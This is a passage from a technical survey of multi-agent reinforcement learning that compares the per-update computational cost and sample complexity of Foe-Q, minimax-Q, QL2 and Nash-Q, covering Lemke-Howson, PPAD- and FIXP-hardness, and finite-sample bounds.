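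The method helps only if every joint action in every state has some chance of leaving the state unchanged, because the largest permitted w is the smallest value of 1/(1 − γT(s|s,a)). At γ = 0.6, if that chance is at least 0.2 everywhere, w can be about 1.14, which lowers the contraction factor from 0.6 to about 0.55. In random games with γ = 0.6, Diddigi and colleagues found that the average error after 1,000 iterations fell from 0.68 to 0.49 with 10 states, but only from 3.99 to 3.75 with 50 states. They give no running times. The method can't help in Littman's soccer game, because two players who step into empty squares always change the state, so w can't exceed 1.

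Ishibashi and colleagues instead reduce the number of states by merging those whose Q-values differ by at most ε for every joint action. They prove that the resulting policies have a duality gap of at most 12ε/(1 − γ)³. The duality gap is the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, and is 0 at an equilibrium. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 12,000ε, which is too loose to be useful for a game whose Q-values differ by at most 2 unless ε is below about 0.0002. In their experiment, the gap was far smaller than the bound. As ε rose from 0 to 2, the number of states fell almost linearly from 760 to 1, and for ε below 0.6 the gap stayed close to that of the full game. With larger ε, the agents often got stuck repeating the same moves.

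Merging states doesn't make each linear program smaller. It also didn't reduce the number solved in this experiment, because Ishibashi and colleagues had to solve the full game first to find similar states. They suggest that one set of merged states might be reused in related games, which would then need fewer programs.

### Fictitious play and gradient updates

Other substitutes for the linear program only approximate its solution. In fictitious play, agent 1 and an imagined foe play the stage game repeatedly, each choosing the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the payoffs these frequencies guarantee converge to the minimax value. Each round of a five-by-five game takes only ten additions and a few comparisons.

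Fictitious play can converge slowly. Suppose that in the two-by-two example both sides start with their first action and choose it whenever there is a tie. After ten rounds agent 1 has played Up three times, and the strategy (0.3, 0.7) guarantees it 2.4. The foe has played Left only once, and its frequencies give an upper bound of 2.9 on the value. An agent that needs several correct digits at every update would do better to solve the linear program. Fictitious play makes more sense if the agent keeps its counts between updates and adds a round or two each time, but then both the strategy and the value lag behind changes in the Q-table.

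Frénay and Saerens (2008), in *QL2, a Simple Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced the program with a gradient rule that uses only basic arithmetic. For each action in each state, a QL2 agent keeps a score θ(a), and plays a with probability e^θ(a) / Σ_b e^θ(b). After every step it does the following:

1. It updates the Q-table as in minimax-Q, but values the next state by what its current strategy guarantees there.
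2. It finds the foe action that does the most damage to its current strategy in the state it has just left.
3. It raises the score of every action that does better than its average payoff against that foe action, and lowers the scores of the others.

If the agent in the two-by-two game starts with equal probabilities, it expects 3 against Left and 2 against Right, so Right is the more damaging reply. Against Right, Up earns 1 and Down earns 3, so the rule lowers the score of Up and raises that of Down. Once the probability of Up drops below 1/4, Left becomes the more damaging reply and the rule reverses these changes. To damp these swings, each action has its own step size, which grows by 1% when successive changes have the same direction and shrinks by a factor of 1.1 when they reverse.

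Frénay and Saerens tested QL2 on a simplified soccer game against a reference agent that had used minimax-Q for a million steps. They trained QL2, minimax-Q, single-agent Q-learning and a rule called Minimax, which picks the single action with the best worst-case value. Every 50,000 steps, each learner played 1,000 games against the reference agent, and they repeated the experiment ten times. After training against a random opponent, Q-learning had an average return of about −0.2 and Minimax about −0.08, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. QL2 and minimax-Q reached about 0 at a similar speed.

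The Minimax result shows that an agent that avoided linear programs by never randomising lost a modest amount in this game. The QL2 result is weaker evidence of optimal play than it seems. A return of 0 means that QL2 matched the reference agent, which had trained against a random opponent for a million steps. A challenger could still beat Littman's policy trained that way, and Frénay and Saerens didn't train challengers against QL2.

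Unlike Foe-Q, QL2 also has no convergence proof. It depends on a cap on the size of the scores, and Frénay and Saerens warn that learning can fail if the cap is too large or too small. The cap was 3 in their experiment, which with five actions limits any action's probability to about 99%. QL2 learned about as well per step as minimax-Q in that experiment. Frénay and Saerens say that the rule takes little computation, but they report no running times, so we don't know how much time it saved.

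## The cost of computing a Nash equilibrium at every update

Foe-Q's linear program uses only one agent's payoffs. Nash-Q has to find strategies that are best replies to each other, so it must solve for all the agents' action probabilities together.

### Why a linear program no longer suffices

In the game below, agent 1's payoffs are the ones from the two-by-two linear program solved by hand above, and agent 2 now has payoffs of its own:

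| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |

In every cell one of the agents gains by switching, so both must randomise. Agent 2 randomises only if Left and Right are worth the same to it. If agent 1 plays Up with probability p, this means p + 3(1 − p) = 2p + (1 − p), so p = 2/3. Foe-Q gave p = 1/4 with the same table for agent 1, but in equilibrium agent 2's table determines agent 1's probabilities.

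Let π and σ be the two agents' strategies and w₁ the most that agent 1 can earn against σ. Then for every action a of agent 1:

- Σ_b Q₁(a,b) σ(b) ≤ w₁
- π(a) × [ w₁ − Σ_b Q₁(a,b) σ(b) ] = 0

The second condition requires agent 1 to use only actions that are best replies. It multiplies agent 1's unknown probabilities by agent 2's, and a linear program can't contain such products. Agent 2 has corresponding conditions with a best payoff w₂.

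Bowling and Veloso note that general-sum stage games call for quadratic programming instead. Olvi Mangasarian and Harold Stone had given such a program in 1964:

maximise Σ_a Σ_b π(a) σ(b) [ Q₁(a,b) + Q₂(a,b) ] − w₁ − w₂

subject to the condition that no action earns agent 1 more than w₁ or agent 2 more than w₂. The objective can't exceed 0, and it equals 0 exactly at the equilibria. In a zero-sum game Q₁ + Q₂ = 0, so the products vanish and the problem splits into Foe-Q's linear program and its dual. In other games the products remain, and a solver that only climbs from where it starts may stop at a local peak below 0.

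### The Lemke-Howson algorithm

In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published the classic method for finding a Nash equilibrium between two agents. Two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when every action that either agent uses is a best reply to the other agent's strategy.

The algorithm starts before either agent has a strategy, when all the actions are unused and therefore settled. It lets one action become unsettled, and then changes one agent's strategy at a time until that action is settled again. Starting with Up in the game above, it makes four moves:

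1. Agent 1 plays Up. Agent 2's best reply is Right, which agent 2 doesn't use yet.
2. Agent 2 plays Right. Agent 1's best reply is Down, which agent 1 doesn't use yet.
3. Agent 1 shifts probability from Up to Down until agent 2 gets another best reply. This happens when the probability of Up is 2/3, where Left becomes as good as Right.
4. Agent 2 shifts probability from Right to Left until agent 1 gets another best reply. This happens when the probability of Left is 1/2, where Up becomes as good as Down.

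Up is now a best reply, so all four actions are settled. Agent 1 expects 2.5 and agent 2 expects 5/3.

At each intermediate point on the path, exactly one action is both unused and a best reply, and releasing it determines the next move. Each of these points therefore has one way in and one way out, so the path can't return to a point it has left. Because there are finitely many points, the path must end at an equilibrium.

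Ties between payoffs can break this argument by allowing more than one next step. Medhin and colleagues warn that Lemke-Howson may fail with a runtime error on such degenerate games. Ties matter for Nash-Q because a Q-table initialized to zero is full of them. The usual remedy is to break ties as if the payoffs differed by tiny amounts.

Changing the starting action can also lead to a different equilibrium. At the narrow bridge, starting with either agent's Go leads to the equilibrium in which that agent goes. If each agent starts with its own Go, both go and both get 0. No starting action leads to the equilibrium in which both randomise.

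The path can be very long. In 2004 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games with d actions per agent in which the number of steps grows at least as fast as 1.43^d, whatever the starting action. The value of 1.43^d is about 6 for five actions and several quadrillion for a hundred. Random games are much easier. In 2008 Bruno Codenotti, Stefano De Rossi and Marino Pagan found that the running time on them grew roughly as the seventh power of the number of actions, and only linearly for a variant designed to recover from a bad first choice.

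### What PPAD-completeness means

Savani and von Stengel's games are hard for one algorithm, but another might still be fast on all games. The complexity class PPAD bears on whether such an algorithm exists. Its defining problem is END OF THE LINE. In Deng and colleagues' description, two small circuits define a graph with 2^n vertices by computing the vertices before and after any given vertex. Each vertex has at most one edge in and one edge out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends. One must exist, but following the path to its end may take an exponential number of steps.

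The Lemke-Howson algorithm follows such a path, so finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that any END OF THE LINE problem can be translated into a two-player game whose equilibria reveal a solution, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, and an algorithm that solved every two-player stage game in polynomial time would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

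Finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. An equilibrium always exists, whereas a typical NP-complete problem asks whether any solution exists. If finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

Approximate equilibria are also hard to compute. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, reviews the known results for two agents with N actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. If ε shrinks like 1 over a power of N, the problem is still PPAD-complete. For a constant ε, a 2003 algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta takes time N^O(log N/ε²). It searches for an ε-equilibrium in which each agent mixes only about (log N)/ε² actions, which always exists. Golowich proves that this exponent is essentially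 the best possible, given two conjectures about PPAD. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, (log N)/ε² is about 690, so the search is impractical.

An ε-equilibrium can also give Nash-Q a value far from the exact one. In the gate game, agent 2 loses only 0.01 by choosing Shut, so Shut is a 0.01-equilibrium. Shut gives agent 1 a payoff of 0, but agent 1 receives 10 at the exact Nash equilibrium. By contrast, an error of 0.01 in solving Foe-Q's linear program changes the value by only 0.01.

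### Three or more agents

With two agents, the equilibrium equations are linear once we know which actions each agent uses, so a game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three agents, each agent's expected payoff contains products of the other two agents' probabilities, so the equations are generally nonlinear.

Suppose three agents stand in a circle and each chooses In or Out. An agent earns 0 for choosing Out. For choosing In, it earns 1 if the next agent is out, −1 if only the next agent is in, and −3 if both others are in. If the next agent goes in with probability x and the third with probability y, the expected payoff of In is 1 − 2x(1 + y).

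No agent can play a fixed action in equilibrium. If agent 2 stays out, agent 1 goes in, agent 3 then stays out, and agent 2 would do better by going in. If agent 2 goes in, agent 1 stays out, agent 3 goes in, and agent 2 would do better by staying out. All three must therefore be indifferent between going in and staying out. This requires x(1 + y) = 1/2 for each consecutive pair of agents around the circle, where x and y are their probabilities of going in. The only solution has every agent go in with the same probability t, where t² + t = 1/2, so t = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366.

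The payoffs are whole numbers, but the only equilibrium is irrational, so no algorithm can write it exactly as fractions. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the complexity class FIXP for computing exact fixed points and proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. Nash-Q with three or more agents must therefore rely on approximations, which carry the risk that the gate game illustrates.

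Computing an equilibrium remains hard in zero-sum games between teams. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when each team has only two agents and ε shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. If teammates could coordinate using shared randomness, a linear program could find an equilibrium.

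### Choosing the best equilibrium

Nash-Q's rule for selecting an equilibrium can also be hard to compute. A natural rule is to take the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that questions of this kind are NP-hard. A later proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm turns a logical formula into a two-player game. The game always has one poor equilibrium, and it has a much better one exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes the formula true. A fast method for finding the best equilibrium would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the formula can be made true.

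The same rule is cheap for correlated equilibria, where a linear program with 25 variables finds the best one in a five-by-five game.

Finding an equilibrium with other specified properties is also hard. Each equilibrium of a two-player game without ties has an index of +1 or −1, and Lemke-Howson always ends at one with index +1. The two deterministic equilibria at the narrow bridge have index +1 and the randomised one has −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding any +1 equilibrium is complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and in which only the far end of a path counts as a solution. Finding the specific equilibrium that Lemke-Howson reaches from a given start is harder still. Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2011 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

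### Stationary equilibria of whole games

Solving one stage game is a step towards finding a stationary equilibrium of the stochastic game. Finding that equilibrium is PPAD-hard, because a one-state game with γ = 0 is a matrix game. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, and therefore PPAD-complete, even for an exponentially small error.

Their result isn't obvious, because an agent with |A| actions in each of |S| states has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Deng and colleagues avoid listing them by working with the action probabilities in each state. They define a map that raises the probability of every action that would improve the agent's value, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The fixed points of this map are exactly the stationary equilibria. The proof also needs the map to be reasonably smooth. If R is the largest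 reward, a change of δ in the probabilities changes the output by at most

9n|S|²|A|²R/(1 − γ)² × δ

For the turn-taking game of Zinkevich and colleagues, the factor in front of δ is 13,824. This is large, but the factor grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so the problem can still be reduced to END OF THE LINE.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang showed in 2022 that a stochastic game can be hard to solve even when its stage games are easy. Finding a stationary equilibrium, even to within a constant error, is PPAD-hard in two-player games where only one agent moves at a time, although solving each stage game only requires taking a maximum over one agent's actions. The hardness also applies to a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find in a one-shot game.

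The optimisation approach has similar difficulties. Prasad and colleagues note that a two-player stochastic game is equivalent to a single optimisation problem with a non-linear objective and linear constraints, and they show that with more than two players the constraints are also non-linear. Earlier methods could not guarantee reaching the global minimum even for two players.

### Have results from 2026 changed this?

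All these hardness results are conditional, because a proof that P equals NP would also make PPAD problems solvable in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026.

In October, OpenAI disproved a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula made of three-variable clauses, takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of about 2^(n log log n/√log n). The PPAD-completeness and NP-hardness results above don't depend on the hypothesis.

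Golowich's bound relies on a separate hypothesis for PPAD. As *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states it, END OF THE LINE takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the combined length of the two circuits and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a power of log n. The new algorithm applies here too, because a formula with about n variables can express the check for a solution. But it reduces the exponent by less than a factor of √log n, which the hypothesis allows.

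Golowich's other conjecture, a PPAD version of the PCP theorem on the hardness of approximation, has fared better. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of theorems proved by an internal OpenAI model, lists a PCP theorem for PPAD. It also lists quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games, but these are for zero-sum games in which the players take turns. None of the listed titles refers to a faster way to find Nash equilibria.

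Huiberts discusses OpenAI's solution to the problem of finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on the size of the program but not on the size of the numbers in it. Megiddo's 1984 method already had this property for Foe-Q when the agent's number of actions is fixed.

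### Small games, many times

Hardness results describe how the time grows on the worst games, and a stage game with five actions per agent is tiny. A simple method is to guess which actions each agent uses, solve the resulting linear equations, and check that no unused action does better. In a two-player game without ties, both agents use the same number of actions in equilibrium, which limits the guesses:

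| Actions per agent | Guesses to check |
|---|---|
| 5 | 251 |
| 10 | 184,755 |
| 20 | about 138 billion |

If each guess takes a microsecond, a complete search takes a quarter of a millisecond with five actions and about 38 hours with twenty. The search finds every equilibrium, so with five actions it is practical to choose the one with the highest total payoff, even though this problem is NP-hard in general.

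An agent that needs only one equilibrium can stop searching once it finds one. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham found in 2004 that trying small sets of actions first outperformed the Lemke-Howson algorithm on many standard types of game. An agent can find equilibria in which no player randomises just by scanning the payoff table.

Nash-Q has to repeat this search at every learning step. If every search is complete, a million steps require 251 million guesses, which take about four minutes at the same speed. With ten actions, a million steps would take about two days.

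Storing old solutions saves less computation in Nash Q-learning than in Foe-Q. Even if the stored strategies are still an equilibrium after an update, the update may have created another with a higher total payoff, so a learner that selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would have to search again.

With more than two agents, the equations for a guess about which actions each agent plays with positive probability are nonlinear, because the expected payoff of an action contains products of the other agents' probabilities. With six agents and five actions each, one stage game has 93,750 payoffs, and each product multiplies five probabilities, one for each other agent.

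Medhin and colleagues avoid computing an equilibrium by having each agent keep Q-values for its own actions only. In their simulations, this performed comparably to the full-information version. However, without the joint-action table, each agent's learning target shifts as the other agents change their policies, a problem Nash-Q was designed to avoid.

### The cost where the convergence theorem applies

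The global optima and saddle points that Nash-Q's convergence theorem requires are much cheaper to find than an arbitrary equilibrium.

To look for a global optimum, the learner finds the largest entry in each agent's table and checks whether one joint action attains all of them. This takes a couple of passes through the n tables.

A saddle point between two agents takes only linear programs. Let v₁ and v₂ be the agents' minimax values. Agent 1's strategy π must guarantee agent 1 its own value and also hold agent 2 to v₂:

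- Σ_a π(a) Q₁(a,b) ≥ v₁ for every action b
- Σ_a π(a) Q₂(a,b) ≤ v₂ for every action b

Agent 2's strategy σ must meet the same conditions with the agents' roles swapped. No condition multiplies π by σ, so a solver can find the two strategies separately. Two linear programs give v₁ and v₂, and two more find π and σ or show that there is no saddle point. At the narrow bridge there is no saddle point, because a driver who secures its minimax value by giving way lets the other driver earn 7. In Bowling's true game, Down meets the conditions because it guarantees agent 1 its value of 0.9 and holds agent 2 to 0.9.

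If the designer already knows that every stage game has a saddle point, the update needs only the agents' equilibrium values, which can be computed with one linear program per agent. This also holds with three or more agents, although finding their equilibrium strategies still involves products of the agents' action probabilities.

Nash-Q is therefore cheap in the games where its proof holds, because it computes the same values there as Friend-Q or Foe-Q. The expensive cases are the stage games outside the theorem, where the agent pays for an equilibrium without a guarantee that the Q-values will converge. With |A| actions for each of n agents, the costs compare as follows:

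| Algorithm | Method per update | Growth with actions and agents | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q | Find the largest entry in one table | \|A\|^n entries | Linear in the table |
| Foe-Q | Solve one linear program | \|A\| + 1 variables, \|A\|^(n−1) constraints | Polynomial in the table |
| Nash-Q with global optima | Scan n tables | n\|A\|^n entries | Linear in the tables |
| Nash-Q with saddle points (values only) | Solve n linear programs | n times Foe-Q | Polynomial in the tables |
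| Nash-Q, two agents, any equilibrium | Lemke-Howson, or guess the actions used | Up to about 4^\|A\| guesses | PPAD-complete; Lemke-Howson can take exponential time |
| Nash-Q, three or more agents, any equilibrium | Numerical approximation | n\|A\|^n payoffs, products of n − 1 probabilities | FIXP-complete if exact |
| Nash-Q, highest total payoff | Search all equilibria | At least as many guesses as for one equilibrium | NP-hard, even for two agents |

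## How many samples these algorithms need

A learner's total computing time is the time per update multiplied by the number of updates, but the convergence theorems don't limit how many updates are needed. They guarantee only that the Q-values eventually converge, whether a learner needs a thousand steps to get close or 10³⁰.

A finite-sample bound gives the number of samples that brings the error below ε with a chosen probability, as a formula in the size of the game, the discount factor or horizon, and ε. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for a particular algorithm in every game of that size. With fewer samples than a lower bound, every algorithm fails in some game. Most of the formulas contain 1/ε², because halving the error of an average takes four times as many observations. They usually leave out constant factors and logarithms, so the figures calculated from them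 here are rough.

### Friend-Q and the single-agent bounds

A Friend-Q agent does what a single Q-learner would do if it chose everyone's actions. Bounds for single-agent Q-learning therefore apply to its values, with the number of joint actions in place of the number of actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the best known one. It assumes a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any state and action on request. With rewards between 0 and 1 and |A| actions for each of n agents, Friend-Q then needs about

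|S| |A|^n / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples. This is a factor of 1/(1 − γ) more than a model-based method needs, which first estimates the transitions and rewards and then plans with them. For a common-payoff game the size of Littman's soccer game (760 states and 25 joint actions), with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples for Friend-Q and 2 × 10⁹ for the model-based method.

Agents that learn by playing differ from the setting of this bound in two ways. The first is that they must explore to sample a joint action, whereas the theorem's simulator supplies any joint action on request. Suppose that each of five agents has five actions and explores on 10% of its moves by picking one at random. Each agent then has a 2% chance of playing any particular action other than its current favourite, so any particular joint action in which all five depart from their favourites comes up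 about once in 300 million visits to the state.

The second gap is between learning accurate Q-values and playing well. If a single agent's Q-values are all within ε of the truth, acting greedily on them gives an expected return within 2ε/(1 − γ) of optimal. Friend-Q agents with separate tables have no such guarantee, because tiny errors can make them break ties differently, as in Melo and Ribeiro's three-agent game.

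### Minimax-Q and Foe-Q

Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, gives a finite-time bound specific to minimax-Q. At every step, the learner draws a state and a joint action independently from a fixed distribution that gives every combination some probability. The learning rate α is constant, and rewards and starting values lie between −1 and 1. Lee works through the case where the players take turns and states that the analysis extends to simultaneous moves with minor changes.

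The proof traps the learner's error between two simpler processes, one always above it and one always below, and shows that both shrink. Let N be the number of entries in the table, and let d_min and d_max be the lowest and highest probabilities of drawing an entry. After k steps, the expected error is at most

27 d_max N √α / (d_min^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5) + terms that shrink at least as fast as ρ^(k/2), where ρ = 1 − α d_min (1 − γ)

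The first part of the error never goes away, because a constant learning rate α keeps the estimates fluctuating. A smaller α reduces this part but makes the rest of the error decay more slowly.

For a table the size of the soccer game's, with every entry equally likely, N is 19,000 and both probabilities are 1/19,000. At γ = 0.9, the first part falls to 0.1 only when α is about 2 × 10⁻²³, and the other terms then take several times 10²⁹ steps to become as small. In general, the number of steps in this bound grows as N⁴/((1 − γ)⁶ε²), up to a logarithmic factor.

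No one could run a learner for that long, but the number is probably so large because of how the proof works, not because minimax-Q needs that many steps. The single-agent bound grows only in proportion to N, and the minimax value has the same non-expansion property as the maximum. Frénay and Saerens's minimax-Q learners also matched a strong reference agent in far fewer steps. Lee's result does show that the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the table, which the convergence theorem did not.

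The bound also covers a Foe-Q agent's values in a two-player general-sum game, because Foe-Q makes the same update.

Lee returned to the problem with Narim Jeong in a paper for the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, which also covers a smoothed version of minimax-Q. That November, Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025) wrote in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* that they knew of no other work that explicitly addressed the question. They proved a bound proportional to 1/ε² for minimax-Q with Diddigi and colleagues' weight w, when each Q-value is a weighted sum of a few features instead of a table entry. Their experiments use neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

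### The other "Nash Q-learning"

Since 2020, papers on sample bounds have often used the name "Nash Q-learning" for a different algorithm from Hu and Wellman's. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) introduced it as an optimistic variant of the original. It is designed for two-player zero-sum games, where Hu and Wellman's algorithm is the same as minimax-Q. A bound for "Nash Q-learning" in these papers therefore usually doesn't apply to general-sum games.

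Bai and colleagues' games last H steps and then restart, without discounting. Each step has its own Q-values, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. There is no simulator, so the players have to reach a state before they can learn about it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps two tables of player 1's return, an upper estimate that starts at H and a lower one that starts at 0.
2. After the t-th trial of a joint action at a given state and step, it updates both entries with a learning rate of (H + 1)/(H + t). It adds a bonus proportional to √(H³/t) to the upper target and subtracts the same amount from the lower one.
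3. It computes a new joint strategy for that state from the two tables.

The learning rate reduces the weight of old targets, which relied on poor estimates of the next step. With H = 10, the hundredth trial has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 under the rate 1/t. The bonus is large for joint actions that the players have rarely tried, which encourages them to try those actions.

In step 3, player 1 maximises the upper estimate while player 2 minimises the lower one, so the stage game is general-sum even though the real game is zero-sum. An earlier algorithm, VI-ULCB, looked for a Nash equilibrium of this stage game, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Bai and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action, and no agent gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing its part.

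With high probability, the true value always lies between the two estimates, and their average gap at the start of the game shrinks like √(H⁵SAB/K) after K episodes, where S is the number of states and A and B are the players' numbers of actions. About H⁵SAB/ε² episodes are therefore enough to learn the game's value to within ε.

Knowing the value doesn't give either player a safe strategy, so Bai and colleagues extract one from the learning history. A player picks a past episode at random and plays its strategy for one step. The player then picks an earlier episode in which the same joint action occurred, with probability equal to that episode's weight in the Q-value, plays that episode's strategy for the next step, and so on. The resulting pair of policies is an ε-approximate equilibrium, but each player has to store its strategies from every episode.

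*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ME-Nash-QL, which removes that burden. The algorithm needs memory only for the Q-tables and produces an ordinary policy that depends on the state and the step. To reduce noise in the updates, it estimates the next state's value as a reference value, which it fixes early and can average over many samples, plus a small correction.

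The bounds below are in episodes. Li and colleagues count single steps, so their figures have one more factor of H. The last column uses the soccer game's 760 states and five actions per player, with H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| ME-Nash-QL | H³SAB/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
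| Lower bound for any algorithm | H³S(A + B)/ε² | 8 × 10⁸ |

The ME-Nash-QL figure is misleading at this accuracy because its formula holds only after about SABH¹⁰ steps, which is 2 × 10¹³ episodes here. The formula gives that many episodes only once ε falls to about 0.001.

All these algorithms control both players during learning. Bai and colleagues also considered learning against a fixed opponent whose unknown strategy may depend on the history of play. Even with two states and two actions per player, finding a best reply to such an opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem whose presumed difficulty some cryptographic schemes rely on.

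### Why more players need exponentially more samples

The learner must sample each entry in a Q-table separately, so the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents, as the table does. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) calls this the curse of multiple agents. It affects every method that estimates Q-values or a model of the game, because both have exponentially many parameters.

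For two players the lower bound grows with A + B, so a learner can sometimes avoid filling in the table, as Nash V-learning does. With many players, no algorithm that seeks a Nash equilibrium can always avoid exponential growth. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) reports that in some one-step games with m players, two actions each and noise-free payoffs, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium takes a number of payoff queries exponential in m. Unlike PPAD-hardness, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because it bounds the number of payoffs a learner must see, even with unlimited computing.

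Friend-Q aims to find the joint action with the highest payoff, which can take exponentially many samples in the number of agents even when all agents share one payoff. Suppose one joint action has payoff 1 and all others have payoff 0. A team can find the best one only by trying joint actions one by one, which takes half of them on average. Finding a Nash equilibrium is much easier, because any joint action in which at least two agents act differently than in the best one is already an equilibrium with payoff 0.

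Song and colleagues studied Markov potential games, a class that includes common-payoff games. In these games, when one agent changes its policy, a single shared function changes by the same amount as that agent's expected return. Their algorithm, Nash-CA, uses single-agent learning to improve one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. Its sample bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, but it may stop at a poor equilibrium.

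### Correlated equilibria

In general-sum games without such structure, agents can avoid the exponential growth by aiming for a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Song and colleagues and *V-Learning* (2021) showed this independently with similar methods. Each agent stores one value per state and a set of weights over its own actions. After taking an action, it treats the reward plus the value of the next state as that action's payoff. It then adjusts the weights with an adversarial bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs an opponent may change at will. Such methods tolerate the shifting payoffs that undermine independent Q-learning.

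The table lists Song and colleagues' bounds, along with an earlier one by Liu and others for finding Nash equilibria. The last column shows only the factor that depends on the number of actions, for ten agents with five actions each.

| Goal | Episodes | Action factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, any game | H⁴S² ∏A_i/ε² | 9,765,625 |
| Nash equilibrium, potential games | Φ H³S ΣA_i/ε³ | 50 |
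| Correlated equilibrium | H⁶S max A_i²/ε² | 25 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁵S max A_i/ε² | 5 |

Here A_i is agent i's number of actions and Φ is the largest value of the potential function, which is at most H times the number of agents.

With the weaker goals, the agents need shared randomness to carry out the result, because they must all switch to their policies from the same past episode. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent may also prefer to disobey an instruction it receives. In two-player zero-sum games, however, each player can follow its own part of a coarse correlated equilibrium independently, and the two parts form a Nash equilibrium.

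### What is missing for general-sum Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman's theorem does not give a rate of convergence. When its condition holds, Nash-Q's updates are the same as Friend-Q's or Foe-Q's, so the bounds for those algorithms apply to each agent's table and give a rate. The finite-sample guarantee for Delayed Nash Q-learning requires a similar condition.

Without that condition, no bound on the error in the Q-values can cover all general-sum games, since Hu and Wellman's learners sometimes failed to converge. Jeong and Lee say the general convergence theory for Nash equilibria is largely undeveloped. Their bound for leader-follower play counts rounds of exact value iteration, so it doesn't give the number of samples a learner needs.

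Liu and others' Multi-Nash-VI has a sample bound for general-sum games because it only has to find some ε-equilibrium, not particular Q-values. It picks a Nash equilibrium of each stage game and uses that same choice to update an upper and a lower table, so the gap between the tables closes even if the choice changes abruptly from one episode to the next. It still has to compute a Nash equilibrium at every update, and the horizon must be finite.

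The finite horizon is a mild restriction if the agents accept policies that depend on the step number. At γ = 0.9 and with rewards of at most 1, the total discounted reward after the hundredth step is less than 0.0003, so they can cut a discounted game off there. Stationary equilibria are harder to find, and with two agents the difficulty is computational. A learner could estimate the transitions and rewards from a polynomial number of samples, but finding a stationary equilibrium of the estimated game is PPAD-hard.
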